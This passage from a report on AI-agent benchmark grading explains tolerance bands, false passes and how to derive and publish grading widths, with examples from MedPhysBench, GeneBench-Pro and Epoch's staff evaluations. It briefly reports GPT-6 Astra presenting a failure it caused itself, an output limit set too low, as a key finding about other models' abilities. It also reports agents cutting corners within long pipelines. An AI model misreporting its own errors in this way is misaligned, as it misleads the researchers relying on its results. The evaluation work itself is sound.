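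| Passes out of three | Claude Code, stage alone | Claude Code, whole pipeline | Codex, stage alone | Codex, whole pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converting tracks to common coordinates | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Locating points on the fly's body | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Recognising when a fly is walking | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Final statistical comparison | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The agents passed 16 of 18 attempts at the first three stages when they did each stage alone, but only 5 of 18 when the stages were part of a longer job. Errors inherited from earlier stages can't explain this drop. The agents did each stage less carefully in the longer job. Claude Code, for example, trained its body-point models for fewer rounds. Codex left out data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images to make a model more robust), which it had used in every attempt at the stage alone.

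A pass rate for a single stage can therefore overstate how well an agent does that stage within a pipeline. The sample is small, and newer models may manage long jobs better, but testing that would require running the whole pipeline.

In the other six attempts, the agents received only the raw data and the scientific goal. Claude Code's average score on the final stage was the same with and without the stage-by-stage instructions, so knowing how to divide up the work was not its main difficulty. Across all 12 attempts, the agents detected one of the 48 significant effects they should have found. A scientist who trusted any of these results would probably have concluded that these neurons had little to do with how flies walk.

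### The same mistake every time

Repeated runs can expose an intermittent mistake, but not one that the agent always makes. With a 15 percent tolerance band, Claude Sonnet 5.5 would have looked perfectly reliable on Nusrat's radiotherapy problems, although it almost always left out the distance correction.

The formula for the observed pass rate makes the difference clear. Suppose an agent analyses 60 percent of tasks soundly, and the grader passes every sound answer and 20 percent of flawed ones. The agent's average pass rate is

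0.60 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 68 percent

If each false pass happens by chance, the agent will almost never get one on the same task five times in a row, and its all-five score falls to about 60 percent, the true figure. But if it writes the same flawed code every time, each flawed task either always passes or always fails, and the all-five score is 68 percent, the same as the single-run score. A reader would take the matching scores as a sign of reliability, although 8 percent of the tasks pass every time with a wrong analysis.

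Most or all runs can agree on a wrong answer. In Wu and colleagues' eye disease study, seven of the nine runs without a supplied plan dropped the same 184 eyes, so taking the most common count would have given the wrong result. In Zhang and Li's test with a missing gene, all 16 runs agreed on an answer that the data could no longer support.

Artificial Analysis classified 1,567 failed attempts by ten leading models. In 57 percent of them, the model settled on a wrong source or interpretation early and stuck with it to the end. Such errors could recur across attempts, because a question whose wording suggests the wrong interpretation may well mislead a new attempt too. The published results don't show how often a model's five attempts shared the same mistake.

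### Would an employer accept the work?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, tested whether models could do its staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe how six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff graded the results by hand against the standard they apply to employees. A score of 100 percent means Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

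Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65 percent. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) count that as a failure, because a manager would have rejected each piece of work or sent it back for revision. The models may also have met mostly the easier requirements, so 65 percent does not mean they did two thirds of the job.

Repetition would not have revealed one of the failures. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for them to finish their answers, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra reported this as a key finding about what the models could do. Repeating the experiment with the same limit would probably have given a similar figure, and a grader comparing the two would have found them consistent.

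Epoch dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Hong and colleagues report that Epoch now partly automates this work. Usually succeeding is good enough for charts because a person can see at a glance whether one is acceptable, whereas a wrong correlation or cell count looks much like a right one.

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index, which combines results from many benchmarks. But Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that in a second round that November, GPT-6.2 Astra met 65 percent of the staff standard and Fable 5.2 met 82 percent. None of the six models in that round fully met the standard on any task, although two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to rely on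 their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. A benchmark with one stored number per question would rarely detect these weaknesses.

The 17-point gap is based on one organisation's standards and probably on few tasks, so it is an imprecise estimate of how far apart the two models are. It is better evidence that two models can tie on benchmarks without being equally useful.

Pass rates are lower on freelance projects. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators judged Claude Fable 5's work to be at least as good as a professional's on 15.8 percent of paid projects, and GPT-5.5's on 6.3 percent. These rates can't be compared directly with GPT-5.5's 66 percent average on spreadsheet questions, because the projects include architecture, animation and other design work as well as data analysis. The evaluators had to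 inspect every project to find the acceptable ones, and a client would have to do the same.

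## How should a band be set, tested and reported?

A benchmark's author can test a tolerance band before any agent attempts the task. The band has to separate the answers that sound analyses give from the answers that plausible mistakes give, and the author can calculate examples of both in advance. A workable procedure has six steps:

1. State the question precisely, and check the reference answer against something other than the code that produced it.
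2. Analyse the data in several defensible ways, preferably with different people, and record every result.
3. List mistakes that an analyst or an agent could plausibly make, and calculate the answer each one gives.
4. Choose a band that accepts all the sound results and none of the wrong ones.
5. Test the grader with further mistakes, with answers that need no analysis, and with values just inside and just outside each edge.
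6. Fix the band before comparing models, so that nobody can pick the width that flatters one of them.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent has to count the patients in a hospital file who are eligible for a study, and the reference answer is 100. Five careful analysts get 98, 99, 100, 101 and 103 because they judge a few patients with incomplete records differently.

The task's author then calculates three wrong answers. Dropping every patient with any missing field gives 91. Ignoring the enrolment deadline gives 112, and counting visits instead of patients gives 140.

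| Band | Accepted range | Sound answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98 to 102 | 4 of 5 | None |
| 5% | 95 to 105 | 5 of 5 | None |
| 10% | 90 to 110 | 5 of 5 | 91 |
| 15% | 85 to 115 | 5 of 5 | 91 and 112 |

Let S be the distance from the reference answer to the farthest sound answer, and W the distance to the nearest wrong one. A symmetric band with tolerance ε sorts all the answers correctly if

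S ≤ ε < W

Here S is 3 and W is 9, so any tolerance from 3 to just under 9 works.

The author shouldn't choose a tolerance of 3, because five analysts are unlikely to have found the full range of sound answers. If n equally careful analysts work independently, the chance that one more gets a result outside their range is 2 / (n + 1), ignoring ties. With five analysts that chance is one in three, and reducing it to 5 percent takes 39 analysts. A tolerance of 5 leaves some room beyond 98 and 103, and the band still ends four patients short of the nearest known mistake.

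### When no band works

Suppose the file lists two eligible patients twice. An agent that keeps the duplicates gets 102. Any band that accepts both 98 and 103 also accepts 102. Narrowing the band to plus or minus 1 would reject 102, but it would also reject two of the five sound answers.

*GeneBench* (Li and Ho, 2026), the predecessor of GeneBench-Pro, warns that when wrong analyses land this close to the target, the grade depends on how someone tuned the tolerance. The task author has to change the data or the question instead of adjusting the tolerance. In simulated data, the task author could add 20 duplicates instead of 2, so that the mistake gives 120. With real data, the prompt could specify how to treat incomplete records. If every sound analysis then gives exactly 100, the grader can require an exact match.

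Another option is to ask for a second number that the mistake changes more, such as how many duplicate records the agent removed. An agent that never looked for duplicates would have to answer zero. Similarly, a task based on Nusrat's beam calibrations could ask separately for the polarity correction, which is 1.0022 in the published example. Leaving out the correction is equivalent to using 1, which the grader would reject with an absolute tolerance of 0.0005.

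### How MedPhysBench derives its widths

The protocols behind Nusrat's medical-physics problems largely fix the method, so sound answers should differ mainly through rounding. None of the protocols sets a tolerance for grading a hand calculation against an exact answer. Nusrat therefore measured how far rounding could move each type of answer, at each level of difficulty:

1. Take 300 problems.
2. Multiply each decimal input by a random factor between 0.9995 and 1.0005, recalculate the answer and record how far it moves. Do this 20 times per problem and keep the largest change.
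3. Take the 99th percentile of the 300 largest changes, which is the change that 99 percent of the problems stay within.
4. Add the error from rounding the final answer to the precision the problem asks for.
5. Choose the narrowest width that covers the total from a fixed list: 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 or 5 percent.

The factor in the second step matches the largest possible error from rounding to four significant figures, 0.05 percent. The table shows the derivation for five of the ten types of calculation, using the largest input effect at any level. All figures are percentages.

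| Calculation | Effect of input rounding | Final rounding | Total | Derived width | Width used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam calibration (TG-51) | 0.252 | 0.05 | 0.302 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Beam setting for a treatment | 0.310 | 0.50 | 0.810 | 1 | 1 |
| Treatment-room shielding | 0.081 | 0.50 | 0.581 | 1 | 1 |
| Radioactive decay | 0.817 | 0.50 | 1.317 | 2 | 2 |
| Dose from a source inside the body (TG-43) | 0.168 | 0.50 | 0.668 | 1 | 2 |

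Beam calibration has the narrowest band because those problems ask for four significant figures in the final answer.

Nusrat doubled the derived width for TG-43, a protocol for treatments that place a radioactive source in or near a tumour. In the hardest of these problems, the source stops at three positions, and the solver must calculate the distance from each to the point of interest. The dose falls roughly with the square of the distance, so rounding a distance of about 0.5 cm to the nearest 0.01 cm can change one position's contribution by up to 2 percent. The five steps miss this error because they change only the numbers printed in the problem.

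When Nusrat rounded the distances in 10,000 problems, the total dose changed by at most 1.0 percent. Adding the 0.668 percent from the table gives about 1.7 percent, which exceeds a 1 percent band but fits within a 2 percent band.

The same gap could exist elsewhere, since Nusrat checked the effect of intermediate rounding only for these distances. The procedure also leaves whole numbers, tables and lists unchanged, so the second step has nothing to vary in the hardest X-ray filter problems, where all the measurements come as a list. The fixed list of widths also makes some bands wider than rounding requires. For example, the shielding band is 1 percent, although 0.581 percent would be enough.

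The derivation also covers only half of the worked example's method. It sets the widths by how far sound answers spread, without using the list of 97 mistakes. Nusrat used that list afterwards to measure the errors the bands miss. Rounding would be the wrong starting point for open-ended data analysis, because choices about cleaning and modelling usually change the answer much more than rounding does.

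### Testing the grader

Nusrat tested the edges of the band by moving reference answers by 0.9 and 1.1 times the tolerance. For example, a reference answer of 200 with a 1 percent band becomes 201.8 and 202.2. The grader accepted all 9,000 answers just inside the band and rejected all 9,000 just outside it. It also accepted 7,334 correct answers converted to an equivalent unit and rejected 8,234 with an incompatible unit.

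Edge tests can expose a reversed inequality, or a tolerance entered as 15 where the program expects 0.15. They can't show that the band's width is sensible or that the reference answer is right, because they take both as given.

Checking the reference answers needs independent evidence. A second program agreed with Nusrat's on all 60,000 problems tested, to within a few parts in a quadrillion. But an AI coding assistant had helped write both programs from the same specification, so any mistake in the specification would appear in both.

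Checking against published examples revealed more. In one shielding example from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the wall should be 836 mm thick, while the rule in Nusrat's problems gives 825 mm. The difference is about 1.3 percent, so the published answer would have fallen outside the benchmark's 1 percent band. Nusrat made this comparison only after running the models. Making it first would have exposed the faulty rule before it affected any scores.

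A trial run with real models can find problems that artificial answers miss. Nusrat ran four models on practice problems and traced the cause of every failure by the three strongest. Four failures were the benchmark's fault. Three came from how the grader read answers, and one from a convention missing from the prompt. Earlier versions of the grader had misread answers such as "2.956 mm Al", where "Al" stands for aluminium. Nusrat added these cases to a permanent set of tests, so a later change to the grader can't bring the faults back unnoticed.

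The tests should also include answers that require no analysis. For the patient count, these might be zero, the total number of rows in the file, and any figure from a published paper on the same data. If a benchmark has many versions of one task, its author can look for the constant answer that passes most often, as Nusrat did.

Mistakes can also cancel each other out, as they did in GPT-6 Luna's beam calibrations, so the author should try them in pairs. This takes little work when each mistake is a small program. The 16 mistakes on Nusrat's list for beam calibration form only 120 pairs.

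### How GeneBench-Pro keeps wrong answers away

An author who simulates the data can adjust the data as well as the band. In GeneBench-Pro, Li and Ho design the data so that any reasonable cutoff for removing bad records leads to the same verdict. They also run ablations, which repeat the analysis with a plausible mistake at one stage, to check that the result misses the target by a clear margin. Each problem contains 3 to 13 decisions (median 6) where a wrong choice would change the answer.

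In one problem about screening for carriers of an inherited disease, the agent gets tables of screened adults, potential partners, control samples and test results, and has to report five probabilities. These include the chance that a person of African ancestry with a negative test is still a carrier (0.0396) and the chance that this person and a partner from the supplied list would conceive an affected child (0.00277).

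Li and Ho identify three shortcuts that lead to wrong answers. An agent might treat misleading DNA signals as evidence that someone is a carrier. It might use one detection rate for everyone, although the test is worse at finding a particular deletion in people of African ancestry. It might also average over only the tested partners instead of the whole list.

The last mistake leaves the first person's risk unchanged but changes the figures for the partner and the child. The grader can catch it because all five probabilities must pass.

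The grader uses exact matches for some answers and absolute tolerances for others. Li and Ho chose the tolerances to allow for differences in numerical methods and software. An absolute tolerance has to suit the size of each answer. A tolerance of 0.005 would be strict for a probability of 0.4, but it would accept an answer of zero for the child's risk of 0.00277.

The paper doesn't list the tolerances or say how far each wrong answer fell outside them. The ten public problems come with their grading files and ablation results, so outsiders can check those. For the other 119, readers have to rely on Li and Ho's statement that the wrong analyses fail. Even thorough ablations cover only the mistakes someone thought of. Li and Ho also read records of trial runs to look for unintended routes to the right answer.

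A cholesterol problem in the original GeneBench shows why one number may not be enough. A study invited 520 people, but only some returned for a fasting blood test. The agent must find which of 60 genetic variants is most strongly associated with untreated LDL cholesterol, estimate that variant's effect, and estimate the average untreated level among everyone invited. The reference answers are variant 42, an increase of 9.96 mg/dL per copy, and an average of 123.09 mg/dL.

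Statins had lowered some of the measured levels, but people with high cholesterol were more likely to return for the test. These distortions push the average in opposite directions, so an agent that ignored both could get close to 123 by accident. A 15 percent band would accept anything from about 105 to 142. The other two answers make an accidental pass less likely. The variant should match exactly, because variant 43 is no closer to being right than variant 7.

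Reviewers found that the GeneBench-Pro graders would have failed some sound analyses, and Li and Ho corrected these cases in different ways. In a problem about mixed ancestry, an agent could assign each stretch of DNA to one population or divide it among populations according to their probabilities. Li and Ho changed the grading to also accept the second approach. In a problem about whether a biological trait causes a disease, they rewrote the prompt to specify the quantity they wanted. In a third problem, it was impossible to tell from the data which copy of a chromosome a signal came from, so they redesigned the data and the prompt. They withdrew two of the 84 reviewed problems.

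### GeneBench-Pro scores

The paper's scores date from 30 June 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each score is the average pass rate across the 129 problems at the model's best setting. Most models attempted each problem ten times, but GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 made only five attempts.

| Model | Pass rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 31.5% | 24.3 to 38.9 |
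| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.7% | 22.5 to 35.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 23.3% | 17.8 to 29.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.0% | 11.0 to 21.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.0% | 8.2 to 16.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8.1% | 5.1 to 11.6 |

OpenAI suggested at the time that models might saturate the benchmark by the end of the year. Li and Ho made many of the problems harder, so the scores are not comparable with those on the original GeneBench, where GPT-5.5 passed 25.0 percent of the time.

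False passes matter more when scores are this low. If the grader accepted every sound answer and 5 percent of flawed ones, GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 28.7 percent would mean that only about 25 percent of its answers were sound.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on 45.7 percent of the problems. These problems may be hard, but a wrong reference answer or a tolerance band that excludes sound work would produce the same result. External review offers little help in telling these explanations apart. The model passed 25.7 percent of the time on reviewed problems and 34.1 percent on the others. The unreviewed problems could be easier or could accept more wrong answers, and the gap is small enough to be due to chance.

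### Using disagreement between experts

When nobody can list the sound methods in advance, the author can ask experts to solve the task and base the band on how far apart their answers are.

Horstmann and colleagues suggest comparing two scientists, but that is too few. Suppose one expert's answer is the reference and a second expert's distance from it sets the tolerance. A third expert who is equally good and works independently would have a 50 percent chance of being farther from the reference than the second, and therefore of failing. Using the largest distance among 19 experts would reduce the failure rate to 5 percent, but few benchmark budgets would cover 19 experts per task.

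Horstmann and colleagues use a related standard for labelling when each of a fly's legs is on the ground. They measure how well the scientist's program agrees with labels made by hand, then require the agent's agreement with the program to be at least 95 percent of that score. If the program's agreement with the hand labels is 0.90, the agent needs an agreement of 0.855 with the program. The threshold reflects how well an accepted method does on the same videos. But an agent could match the hand labels better than the program does and still lose points wherever it corrected the program.

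A band based on expert disagreement will also be too narrow if the experts all learned the same convention, and too wide if they understood the question differently. Experts can disagree by more than a common mistake changes the result, so the band could accept a wrong answer. The author therefore still has to calculate the answers that common mistakes would produce.

### Using the size of error that would change a decision

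A band can also depend on what someone will do with the answer. Horstmann and colleagues use such a rule in the last stage of their pipeline, where the agent reports p-values. The grader accepts an agent's p-value if it leads to the same conclusion about statistical significance as the scientist's at the 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001 cutoffs. It also accepts the agent's value if the larger of the two p-values is at most 1.1 times the smaller.

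If the scientist gets a p-value of 0.048 and the agent gets 0.052, the answer passes because the ratio is 1.08, even though the values fall on different sides of 0.05. If the scientist gets 0.045 and the agent gets 0.051, the ratio is 1.13 and the answer fails, although a 15 percent band would accept it. The rule is much more lenient when both values lie between the same two cutoffs. If the scientist gets 0.030 and the agent gets 0.012, the answer passes with an error of 60 percent, because both values are significant at 0.05 and neither is at 0.01.

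This leniency makes sense if only the conclusion matters, but it can hide a bad analysis. Suppose the study in the patient example needs at least 95 eligible patients to go ahead. An answer of 91 would wrongly stop it. Answers of 112 and 140 would lead to the right decision, so a grader that checks only the decision would pass two of the three wrong analyses. The same mistakes could reverse the decision at a hospital with fewer patients.

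The decision is more useful as an extra limit on the band's width. The tolerance must be at least 3 to accept the sound answers and less than 9 to reject the nearest mistake. The band can also extend no more than 5 below the reference, because the decision requires at least 95 patients. The 5 percent band meets all three conditions.

If the study needed 99 patients, the sound answers would lead to different decisions about whether it could go ahead, because one of them is 98. No band can fix that, so the task should instead ask for a range, or ask whether the file contains enough information to decide.

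Limits taken from professional guidelines need the same care. TG-114, an American guideline on checking radiotherapy calculations, sets limits for when a physicist should investigate a difference between two independent calculations. Nusrat did not use these limits to grade answers, because an exact reference answer has no error to allow for.

### What to publish

Readers can judge a band only if they know why it has that width. For the patient-count task, a benchmark could publish a record like this one:

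| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference answer | 100 eligible patients, each counted once |
| Source of the reference | Written criteria, applied by five analysts |
| Band | 95 to 105 |
| Reason for the lower edge | The lowest sound answer was 98, and the study needs 95 patients |
| Reason for the upper edge | The highest sound answer was 103, and the nearest rejected mistake gives 112 |
| Known false pass | Keeping two duplicate records gives 102 |
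| Known false fails | None among the five analysts |
| Answers that need no analysis | Zero and the total number of rows both fail |

A benchmark that keeps its answers secret could publish the same information with the numbers expressed as percentages of the reference.

The results should include the signed error of every answer, not just whether it passed. With x for the agent's answer and r for the reference answer, the signed error is

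100 × (x − r) / r

Suppose one agent's answers to several tasks range from 4 percent too low to 4 percent too high, while another's are always 4 percent too high. Both agents pass every time with a 5 percent band, but the second agent's consistent error suggests a missing correction, and someone should look at the code. For answers whose reference value is zero, or whose zero point is arbitrary, the error should be expressed in the answer's own units or in standard deviations, as for most of Horstmann and colleagues' behaviour measurements.

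Developers can publish each answer's error while keeping the test private. Nusrat releases the relative error and verdict for each answer under a coded identifier but withholds the test problems and responses. Readers can use these records to regrade the answers with another band, but they can't check whether the grader read each response correctly. An independent reviewer should therefore also see a sample of the responses.

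A tolerance sweep should include half and double the chosen width and, for each known mistake, a width that rejects it and one that accepts it. For the patient count, suitable tolerances would be 3, 5, 8, 10, 13 and 15. The band excludes the mistake that gives 91 at a tolerance of 8 but includes it at 10, and it excludes the one that gives 112 at 10 but includes it at 13. If an agent's score jumps between 8 and 10, that is a reason to check whether the agent dropped patients with missing fields.

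The report should also show how much scores vary between runs, which a tolerance sweep can't measure. Nusrat reran the whole test on five models a day later, and all five scored 1.0 to 3.5 points lower.

When someone finds a false pass or a false fail, the benchmark's maintainers should publish the affected task, the number of changed verdicts, and the scores before and after the correction, as Nusrat did for the shielding problems. The corrected benchmark also needs a new version number so that readers don't unknowingly compare scores from different tests.

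The agent should also know how accurate its answer has to be. An early prompt for the task of locating points on a fly's body gave no measure of success, and the agents' solutions were too inaccurate for the next stage. After Horstmann and colleagues added the error measure and the target, they saw agents checking their own results against the target. A prompt can state the required precision without revealing the hidden reference answer.
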